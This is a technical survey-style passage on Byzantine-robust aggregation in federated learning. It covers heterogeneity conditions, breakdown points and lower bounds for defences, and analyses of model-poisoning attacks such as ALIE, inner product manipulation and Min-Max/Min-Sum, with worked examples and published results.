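With $B=0$, this is the old condition. In the least-squares example, the disagreement and the squared mean gradient are both $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$. In the example with one pixel per class, the disagreement is nine times the squared length of the mean gradient at every setting of the weights, so the condition holds with equality for $G=0$ and $B=3$.

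When the honest workers' combined loss is at its minimum, their mean gradient is zero, so only $G^2$ bounds their disagreement. $G$ therefore has to be large if the workers' individual gradients still differ widely at that point. $B$ accounts for the disagreement that fades as the mean gradient shrinks. Both constants limit how accurate any defence can be.

For convex losses Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with

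$$G^2 = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla f_i(w_*)\rVert^2, \qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1,$$

where $w_*$ is the best joint setting of the weights, $L_{\max}$ limits how sharply any worker's loss curves, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the joint loss rises away from its minimum. These values are safe but can be larger than necessary. In the least-squares example $L_{\max}=1$ and $\mu=1/2$, so the formula gives $B^2=3$ where 1 is enough.

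$G$ can be zero even when the data is sorted by label. If a model is large enough to fit every training image, its gradient at that fit is zero on each image, and so on every worker, however the images are divided. Karimireddy and colleagues study this case, in which $G=0$ and only $B$ matters. When they widened the layers of their MNIST network, their estimate of $B^2$ fell, even with Byzantine workers taking part. But the disagreement disappears only as the model approaches such a fit. If the aggregation rule discards the gradients of workers with sevens, those gradients stay large and keep looking like outliers.

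The constants are hard to estimate for a real model because they have to hold for all weights. Allouah and colleagues tried to estimate them for logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding one digit. They first trained the model without Byzantine workers to find good weights. Then they measured the disagreement and the mean gradient at 101 points on a straight line from those weights to the point where every weight is 10,000. They used the largest disagreement as $G^2$ for the simple condition. For the wider condition, they tried 100 values of $B^2$, found the smallest $G^2$ that each would need, and kept the pair that gave the lowest error bound.

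The bound from $G$ alone was far larger than the bound from the pair, and too large to be of practical use. Both estimates may be too low, because a search along one line can miss worse points elsewhere. The size of the gap is still a good reason to use the wider condition, since the simple one has to allow for the worst disagreement anywhere on the line, even far from any useful model.

### Other ways to divide the data

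Researchers also use milder splits, and what these do to the gradients depends on the share of each class that a worker holds. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, make the connection explicit. Let $q_{i,c}$ be the share of class $c$ in worker $i$'s data and $\mu_c$ the average gradient over all images of that class. If the worker has enough images of each of its classes, then

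$$\nabla f_i \approx \sum_c q_{i,c}\,\mu_c.$$

This holds for any model that trains on labelled examples with an average loss, provided that examples of the same class come from the same distribution at every worker. If the class gradients $\mu_c$ were all equal, the shares would not matter. To check that they differ, Erbani and colleagues trained a small neural network on Iris, a dataset of measurements of three flower species. The three species' gradients pointed in clearly different directions, even though the model learned to tell the species apart.

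The *two-shard* split is the most similar to the full sort. In their 2016 paper on FedAvg, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 workers two shards at random, so most workers had only two digits. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025), Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues use a smaller version as their "extreme" case. They sort 42,000 MNIST images, cut them into 20 parts and give each of ten workers two parts with different digits. Their "mild" case divides each digit's images into ten parts, eight with 10% of the images, one with 5% and one with 15%.

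A *Dirichlet* split, which González and colleagues credit to Hsu and colleagues (2019), draws the class shares at random. In a common form, each worker's ten shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, with the same parameter $\alpha$ for every class. With a small $\alpha$, most of a worker's data comes from one or two classes, and with a large $\alpha$, the shares are nearly equal. ByzFL, the library from González and colleagues, offers both this method and a partly sorted split. The partly sorted split gives a fraction $\gamma$ of the images to the workers at random and the rest in label order, so $\gamma=0$ is the full sort. Fang and colleagues also used a partly sorted split in the experiments described earlier.

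The table compares these splits using the formula for the gradient. It assumes ten equally common classes whose gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles, as at the start of training in the example with one pixel per class. The second column gives the average disagreement as a percentage of its value with one class per worker. The third gives the share of the median worker's data that belongs to any particular class. The mean share is always 10%.

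| Split | Disagreement | Share at the median worker |
|---|---|---|
| One class per worker | 100% | 0% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Two classes per worker | 44% | 0% |
| Partly sorted, γ = 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| Partly sorted, Fang and colleagues | 20% | 6% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 17% | 5% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 9% | 7% |
| "Mild" split, Cambus and colleagues | 0.6% | 10% |

(The last row assumes that all workers end up with equally many images.)

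These values are calculated from the class shares. Measured values would also depend on how much the class gradients overlap, which varies with the model and changes during training. The third column matters most for the coordinate-wise median. In the example with the sevens, the median gradient for the identifying pixel is −0.9 times the median share. At $\alpha=0.5$ this gradient is about −0.047, so a model trained with the median learns to recognise sevens about half as fast as one trained with the mean. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is about −0.001. With one or two classes per worker it is exactly 0, so the two-class split is as bad for the coordinate-wise median as the full sort, even though it has less than half the disagreement.

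### Robust rules that fail without an attacker

If disagreement among honest workers can by itself distort an aggregation rule's output, the rule should fail on sorted data even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this in the early 2020s on a version of MNIST in which each digit has only a fraction as many images as the digit before it. They trained a convolutional network for 4,500 rounds with no momentum and no Byzantine workers, using 32 images per worker in each batch. The table shows mean test accuracy (%) over three runs.

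| Rule | Shuffled data | Sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 ± 0.10 | 98.75 ± 0.02 |
| Krum | 97.95 ± 0.25 | 89.90 ± 4.75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 ± 0.22 | 80.36 ± 0.05 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 ± 0.08 | 82.60 ± 0.84 |

Sorting the data barely lowered the accuracy of plain averaging, so the sorted data still contains everything the model needs. The three robust rules lost between 8 and 18 points. A fifth rule, centred clipping, kept 98.78% accuracy. It limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a starting guess.

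The accuracies overstate how well the models recognise digits. The largest class in the sorted set has 500 times as many images as the smallest, so each class is about half the size of the one before. The test set has the same imbalance. A model that recognised only the two largest classes would score about 75%, one that recognised three about 88%, and one that recognised four about 94%. The two medians score between 75% and 88%, and Krum scores just above 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with these rules learn only the largest two or three classes. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that recognised only three digits would score about 30%.

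The imbalance also explains why the geometric median fails here, although it returned the exact mean in the balanced example. The paper's text gives the number of workers as 20 and its appendix gives 24, but the proportions are the same. With 24, about twelve workers hold the largest class, six the second and three the third, and the remaining seven classes share the last three workers. If the class gradients are at right angles, the twelve workers with the largest class pull the geometric median towards their own gradient with a combined strength of 12. The other twelve pull in several different directions, so at that gradient their combined strength is only about 10. The geometric median therefore equals the gradient of the largest class, and the other classes have no effect. The rule did better than this on real digits, whose gradients overlap, reaching the measured 82.60%, but it still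 lost most of the smaller classes.

The paper is also unclear about whether the shuffled data was balanced. Its results table describes all the data as imbalanced, but the appendix lists both a balanced set and the 500-to-1 set for this experiment, without assigning them to columns. If the shuffled runs used balanced data, the difference between the columns reflects both sorting and imbalance. Comparing the rules within the sorted column avoids this problem because they all used the same data, and only the robust ones failed there.

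Krum and the coordinate-wise median can fail under a milder imbalance too. *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave each of 25 workers 1,000 MNIST images of a single digit, and both rules performed poorly with or without an attack. The paper's own rule, also called LEGATO, mixes each worker's current gradient with its past ones and then averages over all the workers without rejecting any. It was more accurate than Krum and the median when no attacker was present, as one would expect if the damage comes from discarding honest updates.

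## How accurate can any defence be when honest workers disagree?

On the sorted, imbalanced MNIST data, three robust rules failed without an attacker while centred clipping kept its accuracy, so a better rule can prevent some losses. Once Byzantine workers take part, however, no rule can exceed a certain level of accuracy, because the updates may not contain enough information for the server to identify the honest ones.

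### Two situations that look the same to the server

Suppose a server trains a model with one weight $w$ using 25 workers. Twenty of them have the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. The other five have the loss $w^2/2-5w$, which is lowest at $w=5$. If all 25 are honest, their mean loss is $w^2/2-w$ and the best weight is 1. If the five are Byzantine and only pretend to have that loss, the honest loss is $w^2/2$ and the best weight is 0.

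In every round the server receives the gradient $w$ from twenty workers and $w-5$ from five, whether those five are attackers or honest, so it ends up at the same weight in both cases. At $w=0.5$ the honest workers' loss is 0.125 above its minimum in either case, and any other weight does worse in one of them. Choosing the weight at random does not help, because the two excess losses add up to at least 0.25 at every weight. More rounds and larger batches do not help either. In a label-sorted split, the five unusual workers could be the only ones who hold two of the ten digits. The model then fails to learn those digits if the server wrongly ignores these workers, and attackers can influence the model if the server wrongly trusts them.

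Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general version. A fraction $\delta$ of the workers have the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2-\frac{G}{\sqrt\delta}\,w$, and the rest have $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. A loss $\ell$ is *$\mu$-strongly convex* if, for all $w$ and $w'$,

$$\ell(w') \ge \ell(w) + \langle\nabla \ell(w),\, w'-w\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w'-w\rVert^2,$$

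so a model at distance $d$ from the minimum has an excess loss of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The best weight is $G\sqrt\delta/\mu$ if everyone is honest and 0 if the unusual workers are Byzantine. Any output is at least half that gap away from one of the two, which gives

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{G\sqrt\delta}{2\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta G^2}{8\mu}.$$

The example above has $\mu=1$, $\delta=0.2$ and $G^2=5$. (The paper prints $\delta G^2/4\mu$, but its own losses give half of that. The floor is proportional to $\delta G^2$ either way.)

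The proof assumes that the server has no information except what the workers send. A server with a few trustworthy images of its own could test which group is right, so the proof would no longer apply.

### How many Byzantine workers are too many?

In that formula the error grows steadily with $\delta$. Allouah and colleagues showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* that a defence can also fail completely, even when well under half the workers are Byzantine. The cause is the part of the honest workers' disagreement that grows with the mean gradient. The constant $B$ in the $(G,B)$ condition measures this part.

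A simplified version of their construction again has 25 workers. Fifteen have a loss that does not depend on $w$, so they always send 0. Five have the loss $2(w-z)^2$ for some number $z$, and five have $2w^2$. One of these groups of five is Byzantine. The mean loss of the 20 honest workers is therefore either $(w-z)^2/2$ or $w^2/2$, and the server cannot tell which. Whatever weight it chooses, the excess loss is at least $z^2/8$ in one of the two cases.

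The attacker wants a very large $z$, and the $(G,B)$ condition allows it. If the first group is honest, a quarter of the honest gradients are $4(w-z)$ and the rest are 0. Their mean is $w-z$, and their average squared distance from it is $3(w-z)^2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=3$ for every $z$. The same is true if the second group is honest. Because $z$ can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error with five Byzantine workers out of 25 and $B^2=3$.

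For other numbers of workers the ratio is $(n-2f)/f$ instead of 3. No guarantee is possible once $B^2$ reaches this ratio, and rearranging gives the condition that any defence needs:

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the *breakdown point*. It equals the familiar one half only when $B=0$. Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues proved that for strongly convex losses every algorithm has, on some problem, an excess loss of at least

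$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

For non-convex losses, the corresponding lower bound on the squared length of the final gradient is $\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$. The table gives the values for the standard set-up of 25 workers, five of them Byzantine.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ | Floor on excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1/3 | $G^2/24\mu$ |
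| 1 | 33% | 1/2 | $G^2/16\mu$ |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | $G^2/8\mu$ |
| 2.5 | 22% | 2 | $G^2/4\mu$ |
| 3 | 20% | – | no guarantee |

Even at $B=0$, this floor is higher than the $G^2/40\mu$ that the earlier formula gives. Karimireddy and colleagues compared a situation with 25 honest workers to one with 20, whereas both situations here have 20 honest workers and the full number of attackers.

When data is sorted by label, Byzantine workers can reach the breakdown point by matching the number of honest workers who hold one class, which is far smaller than the total number of honest workers. In the example with one pixel per class, the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=9$, so the breakdown point is 1/11. With 20 honest workers, two for each digit, two Byzantine workers are enough to reach it. Suppose they claim that images with the sevens' pixel show ones. Two workers then support each label, and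 the other 18 send 0 for that pixel's weights because the pixel is dark in all their images. Real digits share pixels, so other workers have some influence on the same weights and the count is less exact.

### Why $G$ alone is not enough

One objection to the first floor, $\delta G^2/8\mu$, is that some ordinary problems have no finite $G$. The earlier least-squares example, in which only one of the two workers has a loss that depends on $w$, is such a problem, so a theory that uses only $G$ gives no guarantee for it. The pair $G=0$ and $B=1$ does fit the example, and gives an error floor of zero and a breakdown point of one third. If ten honest workers held each of the two data points, the theory would not rule out a defence against up to nine attackers. Ten attackers could match in number the honest workers whose loss depends on $w$.

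Allouah and colleagues also ran a least-squares test on a small public dataset. Seven honest workers each held one data point, and three Byzantine workers tried four attacks. Training still converged, which the older theory could not explain.

Over a limited range of weights, the same gradients can satisfy the condition with a large $G$ and a small $B$, or the other way round. Someone proving a guarantee can choose the most favourable pair, so a measured split of MNIST does not have one definite breakdown point.

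### How good is a particular rule?

The limits so far apply to any algorithm. To compare actual rules, Allouah and colleagues defined the *robustness coefficient* $\kappa$ in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with mean $\bar x_S$,

$$\lVert F(x^1,\dots,x^n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x^i-\bar x_S\rVert^2.$$

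The set $S$ stands for the honest workers. The server does not know who they are, so the inequality has to hold for every possible choice of $S$.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose five workers send 1 and twenty send 0. The twenty might be the honest ones, and since they agree exactly, the rule has to return 0. But the honest workers might instead be the five and fifteen of the others. Their mean is then 1/4 and their variance 3/16, so the rule's squared error of 1/16 is a third of the variance, which equals $5/(25-10)$.

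In the same example, the rule is inaccurate even when nobody attacks. If all 25 workers are honest, their mean is 0.2 and their variance is 0.16, so the rule's output of 0 has a squared error of 0.04, a quarter of the variance. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Yang and colleagues that any rule that can withstand $f$ attackers may have a squared error of at least $f/(n-f)$ times the variance, even when all workers are honest.

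The next table lists the coefficients from *Fixing by Mixing*, with $r=f/(n-2f)$. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show only how each coefficient grows.

| Rule | $\kappa$, without constants | $n=25$, $f=1$ | $n=25$, $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | $r$ | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.09 | 1.78 |
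| Geometric median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.09 | 1.78 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient approaches zero as the attackers become fewer, while the other rules' coefficients stay near 1. In the earlier example, where workers alternately hold −1 and +1, the mean is close to 0 but the other rules are off by about 1, so their squared error is about as large as the variance even with very few attackers. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end stays close to 0.

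These coefficients are worst cases over all possible vectors. The trimmed mean's coefficient is nearly the best possible, but Allouah and colleagues found that averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before taking the trimmed mean improved accuracy considerably, which the coefficient does not predict.

### From one round to a trained model

A small error in each round could still add up over thousands of rounds. Allouah and colleagues showed that for gradient descent on full gradients it does so only up to a point. If $L$ limits how sharply the honest loss curves and the step size is $1/L$, a step from weights $w$ lowers the loss by at least

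$$\frac{1}{2L}\left(\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2-e^2\right),$$

where $\nabla f(w)$ is the honest mean gradient and $e$ is the length of the rule's error. By the definition of $\kappa$ and the $(G,B)$ condition, $e^2$ is at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2$. As long as $\kappa B^2<1$, the loss is certain to fall until the squared gradient has come down to

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

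Progress beyond this point depends on what the attackers do. With the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, the expression becomes $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which is exactly four times the floor for non-convex losses, and $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes the breakdown condition. The upper and lower limits therefore match up to a constant factor if some rule reaches the smallest $\kappa$, but Allouah and colleagues did not know of such a rule in 2023.

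Existing rules lose their guarantee at smaller values of $B^2$ than the ideal rule does. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, the ideal rule requires $B^2<3$. The coefficients in the table would require $B^2<2.25$ for the trimmed mean, 0.75 for Krum and 0.56 for the two medians, but the true limits are stricter because the coefficients leave out constants.

Heterogeneity can also slow training down. The guaranteed number of rounds grows by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which is three for the ideal rule at $B^2=2$. The 2023 paper left open whether this delay is unavoidable for every defence.

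### Can a large enough model escape the floor?

Every floor so far contains $G^2$ and disappears when $G=0$, which can happen if the model is large enough to fit all the honest workers' images. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach a point where the honest mean gradient is zero, despite the attackers. As the fit improves, the honest gradients shrink and come closer together, so attackers can cause less and less error in a rule whose error is proportional to the gradients' spread. The rule must adjust to the shrinking spread by itself, since the server cannot measure the spread directly.

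The proof requires

$$B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}.$$

The constant $c$ plays a similar role to $\kappa$. The rule's expected squared error must be at most $c\delta$ times the expected squared distance between two honest updates. With $\delta=0.2$ and $c=1$, the condition is $B^2<1/12$. For the geometric median with bucketing, the smallest $c$ in the paper's proof is 16, which lowers the threshold for $B^2$ to 1/192.

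Much of this strictness comes from the proof method, since the later analysis by Allouah and colleagues requires only $\kappa B^2<1$. But some limit on $B$ is unavoidable. In the example with fifteen indifferent workers, the defence fails completely because $B^2=3$, even though every honest gradient is zero at the honest optimum.

Workers with one class each are unlikely to meet the condition. For logistic regression this follows from a short calculation. With all the weights at zero, the gradient of a worker that holds only class $a$ is the product of its average image and a vector that is −0.9 for class $a$ and 0.1 for the other nine. For two different classes, the inner product of these vectors is

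$$2\times(-0.9)(0.1)+8\times(0.1)^2=-0.1.$$

If pixel brightness is never negative, the inner product of the two average images is zero or positive, so the gradients of workers with different digits are at least 90 degrees apart. With equally many workers per digit, the disagreement is at least nine times the squared mean gradient, so $G=0$ requires $B^2\ge 9$. This is far above 1/12 and also above 3, the limit for any defence with these numbers of workers.

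A neural network could do better, because different classes may need similar changes in its earlier layers. If the ten class gradients have equal lengths, $B^2<1/12$ requires an average cosine above about 0.91 between different classes, or an angle of roughly 24 degrees. Even $B^2<3$ requires an average cosine above 1/6. The gradients would have to stay this similar throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues' estimate of $B^2$ fell as they widened their network, but the theorem applies only when $B^2$ is below the threshold.

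They argue that the condition is not very restrictive in practice, because one can choose a smaller $B$ and a larger $G$ over the relevant range of weights. This makes the theorem applicable, but the larger $G$ brings back the floor.

### Does training break down where the theory predicts?

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point with logistic regression on a tenth of MNIST. Ten honest workers held one digit each, and between one and nine Byzantine workers reversed the sign of their gradients. The server averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours and then applied Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed well before half the workers were Byzantine. According to the main text, they failed once the Byzantine fraction exceeded a quarter, but according to the appendix, they failed before it reached a quarter. The two accounts differ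 by only one attacker, since with ten honest workers, three attackers make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%.

This result supports the claim that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point, but it does not confirm the formula. The formula gives a breakdown at one quarter when $B^2=2$, but the experiment did not establish that value independently. The rules might also have failed at a fraction that a better rule would have survived, because their coefficients were too large. A stronger attack than sign reversal might have succeeded with fewer corrupted workers.

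A second experiment compared the predicted error with the measured error on least squares, for which $\mu$ and $L$ can be calculated exactly. It used 20 honest workers and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. Both errors rose similarly as the number of Byzantine workers increased. When more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, however, the predicted error was larger than the loss before training, so the bound was no longer informative.

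### What the 2026 analysis adds

The 2023 analysis assumed that workers compute gradients over all their data. Ruan and colleagues extended it in 2026 to small random batches, which add sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without momentum, the remaining squared gradient is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

If workers send momentum vectors, the $\sigma^2$ part, which comes from noise, fades as training continues, and only $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which comes from sorted labels, remains.

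Their experiments with 17 honest workers on MNIST are consistent with this. With nearly uniform data and one image per batch, momentum brought the robust rules close to the accuracy of plain averaging. With a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$ and 64 images per batch, momentum made almost no difference, and the rules remained clearly less accurate than plain averaging.

Ruan and colleagues also proved a lower bound that depends on the rule's own $\kappa$. For any $\kappa$ with $\kappa B^2<1$, some problem and some rule with that coefficient leave an error of the order of $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. The 2023 lower bound describes the best possible defence, so it can greatly understate the error of a weaker one. With one attacker among 25 workers, the best possible $\kappa$ is 0.04, while the table gives about 1.09 for the median.

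The proof uses an artificial rule that, in every round, makes the largest error its coefficient $\kappa$ permits, always in a harmful direction. An analysis based only on $\kappa$ therefore cannot guarantee a smaller error. The median or Krum may still do better on real gradients, because their errors need not always be that large or point in a harmful direction.

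## How do attackers hide harmful updates in the spread of honest ones?

The robustness coefficient κ bounds an aggregation rule's error in proportion to the variance of the honest updates. An attacker who knows the honest updates can exploit this by sending a vector about as far from the honest mean as the honest vectors are, but in a harmful direction.

Most attacks of this kind have the same form. If $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest updates, every Byzantine worker sends

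$$u = \bar g + \gamma\,p,$$

where $p$ is a direction and the positive number $\gamma$ is the strength of the attack. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the two best-known attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation, in this way. They differ in the direction $p$, but much of their success depends on $\gamma$.

### A Little Is Enough

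The 2019 attack from Baruch and colleagues, ALIE for short, measures its shift in standard deviations. If the honest updates have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in coordinate $k$, each Byzantine worker sends

$$u_k = \mu_k - z\,\sigma_k.$$

The rule for $z$ is designed to make the attacker's value the median. With $n$ workers, a majority is $\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor$, so the $f$ Byzantine workers need $s=\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-f$ honest workers whose values are even further out than their own. If honest values follow a bell curve, the attacker can take the largest $z$ for which

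$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, $s=13-5=8$. The target probability is $12/20=0.6$, which gives $z\approx0.25$, the value that Karimireddy and colleagues used. About 40% of the 20 honest values, or eight, should lie below the attacker's value, so the five Byzantine values take places 9 to 13 in sorted order. The median of 25 numbers is the 13th, so the server uses the attacker's value. A trimmed mean that drops five values from each end keeps all five Byzantine values, which make up a third of the 15 values it averages.

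The February 2019 preprint has $(n-s)/n$ on the right-hand side instead. With the same numbers, this equals 0.68, so $z\approx0.47$. Only about six honest workers would then lie beyond the attacker's value, two fewer than the attacker needs. A review that NeurIPS (2019) published with the conference version restates the formula with honest workers only, which fits the argument. The preprint also adds $z\sigma_k$ instead of subtracting it. If the honest values are symmetric, the sign doesn't affect whether the attack gets past the defense, but it can determine whether the attack does harm.

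Krum is easier to attack than the median. Suppose the model has many weights whose honest gradients vary independently, and let $V$ be the sum of their variances. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2V$, but the attacker's vector is only $(1+z^2)V\approx1.06V$ from each honest update because it lies near their centre. With 25 workers, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine vector has four identical copies at distance zero and 14 honest neighbours, so it scores about $15V$. An honest vector scores about $31V$, so Krum selects the attacker's vector, which has the lower score. The same calculation shows that Krum would still select it at $z=1.2$, nearly five times the shift that the rule for the median allows.

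Even a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation matters over many rounds, because the attacker's shift keeps the same direction while batch noise changes direction from round to round. Over $T$ rounds, random errors of size $\sigma$ add up to about $\sqrt T\,\sigma$, and the constant shift adds up to $T\sigma/4$, which is larger after 16 rounds.

Baruch and colleagues measured how much shift a model can tolerate by moving every worker's update by the same number of standard deviations, with IID data and no defence. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations lowered it to 77.8% and 17.5%, respectively. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to greater disagreement among workers on its harder images, which makes one standard deviation a larger shift relative to the mean.

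Averaging dilutes a shift small enough to hide in the spread of honest updates. When 12 of 51 workers on MNIST sent updates 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, the average moved by only about 0.35 standard deviations, and plain averaging produced a more accurate model than every robust rule tested.

### Inner product manipulation

ALIE shifts every coordinate in proportion to its spread. *Inner product manipulation* (IPM) instead sends a multiple of the honest mean with the sign reversed:

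$$u = -\varepsilon\,\bar g.$$

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, designed an attack to exploit a gap in the guarantees of the time, which limited the distance between the server's output $F$ and the true gradient $\nabla f$. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\,\langle\nabla f, F\rangle$, so the loss falls only if the inner product is positive. If the true gradient is 0.1 and a rule guarantees an output within 0.2 of it, the output may still be −0.1, which would increase the loss. An output with the wrong sign becomes more likely late in training, when the true gradient approaches zero but the batch noise does not.

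Karimireddy and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.1$. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, this barely affects a plain average:

$$\frac{20\,\bar g-5\times0.1\,\bar g}{25}=0.78\,\bar g.$$

The model still moves in the right direction, but its steps are 22% shorter. They would have been 20% shorter if the five corrupted workers had sent zeros. These workers would need $\varepsilon>4$ to reverse a plain average.

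The same vector can defeat a rule that favours central vectors, because a vector close to zero often lies between honest updates that point in different directions. Xie and colleagues give an example with nine workers. Six honest ones send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three Byzantine ones send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. The score of −0.1 is 0.0244, because two of its neighbours are identical copies and the other two are the smallest honest values. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

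Large values of $\varepsilon$ work better against the median. In another of their examples, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. Any two false values below the honest ones would have the same effect, because the smallest honest value would still be the median. Xie and colleagues proved that if the Byzantine workers are one short of a majority, they can reverse the expected direction of the median whenever the mean gradient in every coordinate is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this bound is $0.29\sigma$.

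In 2019 tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the median failed against 12 Byzantine workers at every positive $\varepsilon$ tested. Krum, facing 11, failed at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $1$ but withstood the attack at $\varepsilon = 10$. Blanchard and colleagues had found Krum safe against a similar attack because their attacker sent a very long reversed gradient, which Krum easily rejects. The 2019 tests used close to the largest possible number of attackers, so they are much harsher than tests with the usual five out of 25.

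*Sign flipping* is a simpler attack in which a Byzantine worker reverses the sign of its gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues call it bit flipping and note that faulty hardware could also cause it. If the worker computes its gradient on the whole dataset, sign flipping is IPM with $\varepsilon=1$, and five attackers out of 25 reduce a plain average to 0.6 of the honest mean. When honest updates agree closely, a reversed gradient is easy to spot because it is twice the gradient's length away from all of them.

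### Min-Max and Min-Sum

ALIE calculates the attack's strength by assuming that honest updates follow a bell curve, and IPM lets the attacker choose the strength $\varepsilon$. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) describes two attacks that instead measure how far apart the honest updates $g_i$ are and use the largest strength that keeps the false update within that range. Neither requires the attacker to know the server's aggregation rule.

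*Min-Max* makes $\gamma$ as large as possible while the false update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert u-g_i\rVert\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

*Min-Sum* limits the sum of squared distances, which must not exceed that of the worst-placed honest update:

$$\sum_i\lVert u-g_i\rVert^2\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2.$$

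Suppose the honest updates are 1, 5, 6 and 8, and the attacker wants to pull the average below the honest mean of 5. The largest gap between honest updates is 7, and Min-Max must stay within that distance of every honest update, so it cannot go below $8-7=1$. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates. The limit is the largest sum for any honest update, which is $16+25+49=90$ for the update 1. A false update $u$ has a sum of $4(u-5)^2+26$, which also reaches 90 at $u=1$. Both attacks therefore send 1, the lowest honest value.

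In one dimension, a Min-Max update always stays within the range of the honest values, but in higher dimensions the honest updates may point in many directions and leave room for a malicious update on the opposite side of zero from their mean. If the honest updates are all at distance $s$ from their mean, Min-Sum lets the attacker send an update up to distance $s$ from the mean too. This update can point opposite to the honest mean only if $s$ is greater than the mean's length. Under the $(G,B)$ condition with $G=0$, this requires $B>1$.

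Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions $p$, which were the negative of the honest mean, the negative of its sign in each coordinate, and the negative of the standard deviation. The best direction varied. In an attack on Krum with MNIST, the negative of the mean raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while the negative of the sign lowered it by 24.1. An attacker can find the best direction in advance by testing them on a small simulated system. For 100 workers with 20 attackers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulated 20 honest workers and four attackers, and the best direction in the simulation was also the best in the full system.

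The table shows some of their 2021 results. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine, and the attacker knew the honest updates. CIFAR-10 was split IID, and FEMNIST was split by writer. The attack in the last column searches for the best strength against the server's actual rule. All columns after "No attack" show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Data | Rule | No attack | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fitted to the rule |
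|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| | Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| | Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| FEMNIST | Krum | 69.3% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 30.0 |
| | Trimmed mean | 86.7% | 19.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| | Median | 77.1% | 12.0 | 26.7 | 17.1 | 30.2 |

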